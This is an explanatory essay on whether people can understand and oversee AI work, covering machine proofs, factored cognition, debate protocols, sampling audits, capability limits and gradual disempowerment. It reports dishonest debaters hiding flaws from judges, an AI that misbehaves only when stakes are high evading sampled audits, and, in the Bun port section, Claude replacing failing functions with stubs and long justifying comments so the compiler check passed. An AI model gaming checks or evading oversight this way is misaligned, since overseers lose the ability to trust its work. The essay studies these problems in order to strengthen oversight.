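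A machine-made proof may not become understandable with time alone. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians later produced simplified and formalised versions, but both still needed a computer to work through a large number of cases. The Riemann proof looks more promising because its difficulty seems to lie in theory that people already teach each other, not in thousands of unrelated cases.

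### Refereeing a 940-page human proof

AI has also sped up the checking of a human-written proof. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a decade when Alpöge's announcement led him to release a 940-page manuscript that he said was far from ready. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove. Since the hypothesis is true, the step is too, but the manuscript gives no independent reason to believe it.

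The volunteers finished refereeing within ten days, whereas a manuscript of this length would normally take months or years. But finding a fatal gap is easier than understanding a correct proof. Mathematicians can reject Masullo's argument once they understand one step and see that everything else depends on it, but to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, they need to see how all the main steps fit together. The refereeing is good evidence that AI can speed up verification of human work, and weaker evidence that it can speed up comprehension.

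### Evidence to look for by the end of 2027

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it and independently reconstructing its argument. Dozens of people have already rebuilt the Riemann proof. An independent reconstruction of its argument would be much better evidence that people understand it.

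If people have only begun to digest the proof, then by the end of 2027 someone outside Anthropic should have written out the whole argument for the upper bound in words, without referring readers to Lean. Several number theorists should be able to lecture on it without AI and answer questions that the text doesn't cover, such as why the chain of lifts has to be about √X long. Sharpening the upper bound themselves would be better evidence of understanding than a good summary, because it usually requires knowing where an argument has slack. The best evidence would be a new definition that makes the first step much shorter and helps people prove something else. Graduate students might then learn the proof in a one-year course.

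De Toffoli and Duede's pessimism would look justified if more expositions appeared but left the same thirteen hypotheses unproved. It would also look justified if experts could explain the last two steps but could still say nothing about the first except that Lean accepts it. New theorems based on the method would not count against that pessimism if machines had found them and nobody could explain them either.

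If checking is enough, as some people think, mathematicians should be able to build safely on the theorem without understanding its proof. That view would gain support if no checker found a mistake and the hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis caused no surprises. A bug in a checker's kernel that affected the proof would count against it, though using several independent checkers makes this very unlikely.

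One famous proof is an easy test of whether people can come to understand machine-made proofs, because it attracts far more attention than most machine-made results ever will. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that came with OpenAI's bulk release of mathematics papers in October and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but says he understood none of them. A fairer test would be to pick fifty of those papers at random at the end of 2027 and count how many have at least one person who can explain, without AI, why the result is true.

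## Whether a large judgement can be split into pieces that fit one mind

Even if no one person can explain a machine's result, many people could each judge a small part of it. If every question can be divided into parts small enough for one person to keep in mind, working memory no longer limits how large a question people can judge. The research non-profit Ought called this approach factored cognition, and set out to learn whether people who each handle one small piece, without knowing the whole problem, can answer difficult questions together (Ought, 2018).

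### A person who can consult copies of themselves

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an extreme version in 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too, so Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. In practice, AI systems trained to imitate people would stand in for the copies. The process ends only if each copy answers the questions it can and splits up the rest. For example, someone proving a conjecture might ask for three lemmas, and the copy working on one of them might ask for three simpler ones.

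Suppose each person has 15 minutes and can ask ten sub-questions, and people split questions this way at six levels. The bottom of the tree then has a million tasks, with another 111,111 above them. Answering the original question takes about 278,000 hours of work, or 139 working years. But nobody works for more than 15 minutes, and if everyone on a level works at the same time, the answer arrives in under two hours.

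The person at the top still has to read the ten answers they receive. At 238 words a minute, they can read 3,570 words in 15 minutes, so the answers can average at most 357 words. Everything the million workers found has to fit into those 3,570 words. This is easy if the question is whether a name appears in a huge archive, because each worker can pass up a yes or a no. It is much harder if nobody lower down knows which details will matter higher up. Comprehension of the subject may be distributed across the group, while the person at the top understands only a summary.

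Mistakes also add up. If the answer is right only when every task is done correctly, and each task goes wrong once in a million times, the tree produces the right answer about 33% of the time. Giving each task to several people would help, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

In a comment, Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, each person working for a day and passing ten questions to the level below, might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. That would take more than a billion days of work. Another commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Splitting a subject among many people doesn't remove the burden of knowledge if each piece makes sense only to someone who has studied for years.

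### What Ought and its colleagues tried

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a test of programming by relay that 103 programmers took part in from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

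On one problem, a one-line bug was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players. One participant recalled sometimes spending all ten minutes reading what others had tried. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But the players were new to relay, only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone. The results show that dividing work is difficult for beginners, but they don't show that it's impossible.

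Ought then switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers, which is often easier. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The experts had read the review, while the judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, each of which other judges settled in the same way. In one tree of questions, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without producing an answer. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

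Ought (2020) describes the final experiment, in which an expert made a true or false claim about a film review and built an argument for it. Another expert chose quotes that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. They analysed 49 arguments.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
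| The claim and quotes | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotes, one step at a time | 69% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy in the last row fell as low as 55%. The method was also better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones. In the last row, it judged 24 of 25 false claims correctly but only 10 of 24 true ones.

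One mistake shows why some judgements are hard to split. The false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered, and no short quote contained enough of them to correct the impression. Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and turned to building AI tools for reasoning, so the general question stayed open.

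### Finding the right place to cut

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks these failures were predictable because finding the right division is most of the problem. Companies have strong reasons to divide intellectual work well, yet often do it badly. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two together. He accepts that production lines divide work well, but a general method has to divide every sub-problem, and one that can't be divided may spoil the whole answer.

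In the earlier power-grid example, a better division would have included the question of whether the maintenance and the plant closure were safe together, but whoever divides the work has to suspect that the two interact in order to include it.

With enough workers, checking every combination of facts can sometimes replace that suspicion. A plan with 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, which a million workers could check, but it also contains about 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. If an insight requires one worker to hold many facts in mind at once, even a huge tree of workers may miss it. An engineer who replied to Wentworth had seen that the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the software, and that team members had to understand much of one another's work to notice such solutions.

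Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. He thinks copies of one AI system would have less office politics than a company, and that developers could design an elaborate method of cooperation once and use it for every copy. He had predicted that the relay would go badly, so its failure barely changed his view of much larger systems.

### Debating one branch of the tree

Debate relies on AI systems to find the right place to split a judgement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the system that wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one AI defended the power-grid plan, the other could show the judge, side by side, that the closure is safe only when no lines are down and that the schedule takes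 lines down.

A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments. In the tree with a million tasks at the bottom, the judge would look at seven tasks, one on each level, instead of all 1,111,111.

For example, suppose Alice, one of two debaters, claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. She also has to state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition in each round and whether that last number is prime.

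Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. Unlike the sum-check protocol, a debate can end with a question that a person understands.

The judge's share of the work can also be tiny. In a method analysed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s simple logical steps, the number of bits the judge has to read is at most:

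log₂ s + 3

That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. On this measure, the human's work hardly grows as the problem gets larger. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could point to the wrong half of the range only because he could count the primes himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges, many on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

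Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests can prove that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X except itself. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to say which, he would have to find out where the factors are, which is extremely hard.

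Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through that trick, but they found more convincing versions in physics. The dishonest debater repeatedly adds a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater has probably collected several false claims that help support a false answer. The judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed, which can also happen when the argument is honest.

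Random checks help as little here as with an ordinary long proof. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on debate only when an argument is small enough for such checks to work, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They also noted that experts often use concepts and experience they can't turn into steps a layperson could check.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

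### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
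4. She divides that sub-claim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge the last piece. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities turn out to be, provided she named the right direction.

Suppose that Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false, which implies that her overall claim fails. Alice has to guess which one to challenge, so she will probably pick a true one. Bob gave that one a 90% chance of being true, so his error and her reward are both small. The researchers proved that Bob can, on average, counter any dishonest Alice this way with not much more computing power than she has.

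An honest Alice can win under two assumptions. **Provability** means she can correctly answer every sub-question that comes up. **Stability** means small doubts about the sub-claims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

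For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If 10 of those 40 were picked at random and overturned, the majority would be gone. Each supporting study would have a one-in-four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would be certain to fall, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims all being true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to make it certain that one is wrong.

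The protocol takes less work than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims. It is therefore better suited to questions that people settle by weighing a lot of evidence than to long proofs in which every step is essential. If Alice can't find a stable division, she loses even when she is right, which is safe but unhelpful.

Splitting a claim into many parts at once also takes a lot of computation. In the proof, the limit on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of q × 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. The factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

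### How well people judge debates

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading a short argument for each side did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Longer debates worked better in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people debated questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

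In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, as supporters of debate would hope to see as AI improves.

Later results are mixed. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% over a single AI adviser, but helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics. The same year, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested simple ways to help people check an AI system that was usually right. Showing arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong, but did not help overall.

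The best results came from experiments in which judges could understand a text but didn't have access to it. A single quote can supply the missing information in seconds. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker language models as judges and compared several kinds of disadvantage a judge might have. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked the text, and results on tasks such as mathematics and programming were mixed.

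### Whether accuracy holds as the gap grows

A small experiment in the 2018 proposal varied how much the judge could see. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. Removing two pixels lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points without debate and by only about 4 with it. This result may not carry over to debates in words, because a clever argument can mislead a judge in ways a pixel can't.

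In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimated what happens when the gap is in ability. Language models of different strengths played four games in which a weaker model tried to oversee a stronger one. The researchers used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if people built up to a stronger system in stages, with each trusted model overseeing the next. For a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimates were:

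| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success fell further as the gap widened. Debate did best, but part of its lead may come from the format, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. All the players were language models, so these figures are a rough guide to how people would do.

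Splitting a judgement would overcome the ceiling if people stayed as accurate, without more time, as the gap between their ability and the AI's widened. To test this, researchers could give similar groups of judges an hour per debate, with debaters from several generations of AI. The questions would depend on concepts the judges had never learned, and researchers would train the dishonest debaters specifically to hide flaws in their arguments. Suppose judges were right 85% of the time when the debaters were 200 Elo points above them. If they still scored about 85% at gaps of 400 and 800 points, the ceiling would not apply to this kind of judgement. If they fell to 70% and then 55%, debate would have extended people's ability to judge by only a few generations of AI.

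## What each answer implies for long-run oversight of AI

Governments and AI companies can't wait for such experiments to show whether human judgement keeps up, because they are already deciding how much work to hand to machines and how much of it people should check. If the gains from tools for thought compound, the best policy is to build more of these tools soon. If those gains have a limit, people have to slow AI down, enhance the brain or accept delegation. If checking is enough, the money should go into specifications, audits and sampling. Programmers face this choice first, because AI already writes more code than they can read.

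### Code that outgrew its readers

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae (2026). Each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If a colleague needed ten minutes to read one engineer's daily code in 2024, it would now take more than seven and a half hours at the same pace.

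*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Bun, which Anthropic bought in 2025, runs JavaScript outside a web browser and had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. The programmer Jarred Sumner wanted to rewrite it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors, and thought this would take a small team a full year. Sumner finished in 11 days by supervising about 50 automated workflows in which many copies of Claude did the work. The new version added more than a million lines.

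At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, to read the original code. The million new lines would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years. To read them in the same 11 days, Sumner would have needed 57 people reading eight hours a day. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, 390 times as fast as that reviewer reads.

Sumner relied on other checks. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, each stating something the program should do. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong. They caught several bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same piece of memory twice. Sumner fixed recurring problems by changing the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.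 By July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had found traces of the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

Bun was an unusually favourable case. Sumner could compare the new program with a working one, and the same tests worked for both languages. Sumner also had Claude keep the old structure so the team's understanding of the Zig version would carry over. A team that asks AI for an entirely new program starts with no such understanding.

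In other posts from 2026, Willison discusses "cognitive debt", which programmers take on when AI writes code so fast that they lose track of how it works. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey saw this in a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Willison has also got lost in projects after adding features without reviewing the code. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, but a student project is much smaller than Bun, so a team can lose track of its code long before it reaches a million lines.

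### If tools compound, build them early

People who share Engelbart's hopes, such as Matuschak and Nielsen, want more investment in tools for thought. If gains compound, an early start is worth much more than a late one. Suppose people's ability with tools grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a research programme could raise the rate to 0.25. If the programme starts now, people will have twice as much ability in 14 years as they would have without it. If it starts in ten years, they will have only 22% more by the same date.

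AI could build many of these tools, and programmers have begun to try. Nathan Baschez, whom Willison quotes, asks a model for two versions of each plan, a technical one for the model to follow and an entertaining essay to build his own intuition. Willison asked an AI to explain a new feature as a comic strip, but the strip wasn't good enough to publish. Neither measured how much more he understood as a result.

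The main risk is that the tools improve machines faster than people. Mathematicians built Lean's library, mathlib, to organise mathematics that people had written, but it now helps machines produce proofs that nobody has read through. If a tool raised the growth rate of human understanding by 0.05 and that of machine reasoning by 0.1, people would understand more each year and still fall further behind.

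Funders can reduce this risk by paying for results that only people can show, such as higher scores on new problems with the AI switched off. They can also favour tools that relieve a specifically human limit, such as our small working memory. A diagram that lets someone compare dozens of cases at a glance helps a person a lot, but probably helps a machine less if it can already compare them all.

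### If checking is enough, someone still has to choose the checks

Kleppmann and others who expect AI to make formal proofs much easier to produce have the most developed version of this policy. Companies would write down what a system must and must not do, and machines would prove that it meets as many of these requirements as possible. Independent auditors would check the rest by inspecting a random sample of the system's work in depth.

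Checking a random sample of an AI system's decisions works well for common faults. If 1% of the decisions are seriously wrong and auditors can recognise a wrong one, auditors who inspect 300 at random will find at least one about 95% of the time. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 3%. Auditors would need to inspect about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance, so sampling is a poor defence against a rare disaster or an AI that misbehaves only when the stakes are high.

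More AI reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bugs independently, both will miss a given bug 1% of the time. If they miss the same bugs, as two copies of one model may, 10% still get through. Giving each reviewer separate instructions, as Sumner did, probably removes some shared mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

The greater danger is that people lose the ability to tell whether they are checking the right thing. In a small example from Sumner's project, Claude was told to get the Rust compiler to accept every part of Bun. It began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the function's job, and it wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation,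 and the problem was gone within a few hours.

The compiler would have accepted the stubs. Sumner was able to correct the check because he knew what the functions were for. Bun's tests would also have caught many of the stubs, because the people who wrote the tests had that knowledge too. If a company relies on checks for 20 years, it may have nobody left who knows enough to write new ones.

Companies can test for this loss each year by having outsiders make small, harmful changes to a copy of the specification and asking reviewers to find them without AI. One change might replace "no payment without a signature" with "no payment without a signature on file", which an old signature would satisfy. If reviewers found 90% of the changes one year and 60% a few years later, the company would be losing its ability to say what it wanted proved, even if the proofs were still perfect.

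### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

If tools can raise human understanding only so far, the obvious response is to keep machines from getting too far beyond that limit. Mario Zechner, who created an AI agent framework, recommends that individual programmers limit how much code their agents write each day to what they can review. Someone who reviews 200 lines an hour for four hours a day would accept 800 lines a day. At the peak of the Bun port, Claude wrote that many in about 37 seconds.

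OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed the limits on 30 November 2026. Their main reason is that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

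Altman and Brockman propose two principles for limiting how much smarter than people AI can get. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

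For a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads n words one at a time and, before each, gives the word that actually comes next a probability p. Its loss, L, is the average number of bits of surprise, and its perplexity follows from the loss:

L = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

Perplexity = 2<sup>L</sup>

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The loss is their average, 2 bits, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. In practice, models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from learning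 to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons against basing a limit on loss. Loss covers only the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes models capable. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches them to solve science problems and write code. Loss is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

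OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity scores hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with downloadable weights improve about half as fast at fixed perplexity as the best such models do overall. If this holds for the leading companies' models, a year of progress would take at most about 23 months under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into other methods.

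### Measuring comprehension instead

Perplexity would not measure human comprehension even if nobody could game it. Two companies' models could have the same perplexity even if one company's staff could explain most of what their model builds and the other's could explain almost none of it. Benchmarks that cover reinforcement learning would answer Kaplan's first objection, but they also test only the model. Altman and Brockman's measure does not include people, although they want to limit AI *relative to people*.

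Their monitoring test comes closer, but an alarm can stop an agent from opening a forbidden file even if no one understands what the agent was trying to do. People can also hand the monitoring itself to another AI.

Geoffrey Litt suggests a better standard in a talk that Willison describes. He argues that programmers need to understand an agent's work well enough to take part in the next step. A company could test this every three months by drawing 350 AI-made changes at random. For each change, the person responsible would predict, without AI, how the system will behave in a new situation, choosing from four possible answers. The examiners could then run the system to see which answer was right, so they wouldn't need to understand it better than the staff do. The score, U, would be corrected for guessing, as Oberauer's memory scores are. With 70% correct and four options, U is (0.7 − 0.25)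 / 0.75, or 0.6. A sample of 350 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% correct to 60% by the next test. At an hour per question, each test would take about nine weeks of one person's working time, which a large AI company could easily spare.

Outsiders would have to choose the changes and questions, or the company could pick easy ones. Some questions should combine different people's changes, since two engineers can each understand their own part and miss a conflict between the parts. The test would show whether people understand what an AI has built, not why it built it, so it would supplement other safety tests.

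A company could then move to a more capable model only if U had not fallen. This rule would also help settle the dispute over tools. If the gains from tools compound fast enough, U will stay level through many generations of AI and the rule will rarely delay anyone. If those gains have a limit, U will fall with each new generation, and companies will have to choose between stopping and dropping the rule.

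A pause gives people more time to catch up, but the pauses so far have been short. Faisal reports that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer. In six 40-hour weeks, one reviewer could read 48,000 lines of code, or less than 5% of the new version of Bun.

### Making people smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has argued for using the time gained to increase human intelligence. The arguments for a ceiling all depend on the brain's capacity staying fixed, and biological enhancement would change that. Someone who could keep six variables in mind instead of four would get more out of existing notations and diagrams.

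The method closest to use is embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and a clinic can estimate from each one's DNA how the resulting child is likely to score on a trait. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by about 11.5 points on average if the genetic prediction were ideal. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the predictions then available.

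Even a moderate gain in average IQ would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If a group's average rose from 100 to 110 with the same spread, the share above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 100. If these people made a disproportionate share of discoveries, the whole society would benefit. But a higher IQ score doesn't necessarily mean a larger working memory, and nobody knows how much a higher IQ would help someone follow a machine's reasoning. Selecting embryos for intelligence could also favour genes that cause harm in other ways, and it would widen inequality if only rich families could afford it.

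The timescale is the most serious problem. A child from an embryo chosen at the start of 2027 would turn 29 in 2056, and 29 is about the average age at first patent in most of the fields Jones studied. OpenAI's leaders have said that AI systems may be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Enhancement could compound, since smarter people might find better methods of enhancement, but each round would take almost 30 years, while AI companies release better models several times a year.

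Enhancing adults would be much faster, but existing drugs have small effects at best, nobody has shown that gene therapy can make a healthy adult more intelligent, and a brain implant would still leave its user thinking at a human pace. Unless one of these methods improves greatly, enhancement can help with oversight only if people also slow AI for decades, so it is mainly a reason to want a long pause.

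### Handing over decisions and losing influence

People could also accept that they will understand less than machines do, and focus on setting goals. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki reject full automation as unfulfilling and dangerous, and see a long-term role for people in "deciding what is worth doing". Choosing a goal takes far less attention than following every step, so this division of labour could last much longer than line-by-line review.

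But people also need to understand their options to choose well between them. Suppose a city council lets an AI system prepare its budget. The system's plans are better than the staff's, so each year the council accepts more of them and employs fewer people who could write an alternative. After 15 years the council still votes, but it chooses between three plans the system wrote, using the system's summaries of their effects.

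*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could lose control of their future in this way even if there is no single failure and no AI tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people, in part because they needed people to run them. Companies needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people had some influence even where they had no vote. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose one of their main reasons to consider what people want.

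Each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to whoever makes it, because a company that keeps slower human managers loses customers to one that doesn't. Losing human control in one part of society also makes it harder to keep control elsewhere. For example, companies run largely by AI could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept those laws. If people handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, they would be making only about 12% of them after 20 years, and no single year would stand out as the one when they lost control.

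One reply is that people can keep influence without doing useful work. Pensioners, for example, have votes, property and legal rights, and governments take their interests seriously. But the judges, police officers and civil servants who uphold those rights are also people who expect to grow old. Nobody knows whether the rights would survive if machines did those jobs too.

A stronger reply is that well-aligned AI would protect people from this process. If everyone had an AI adviser that served their interests, it would warn them when they were losing influence and help them organise to keep it. But companies that saw the danger could still be afraid to slow down before their competitors did. People would also have to understand the warning well enough to act on it, or trust the adviser to act for them, which would hand one more decision to AI.

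Kulveit and his co-authors don't consider the outcome inevitable, and they propose measuring how much influence people still have. One way would be for the council to switch off its AI system for a month each year and have its staff prepare part of the budget themselves. If they finished in two weeks the first year, needed four the next and couldn't finish the year after that, the council would know it could no longer take the decision back from the AI, even if every budget so far had been good.
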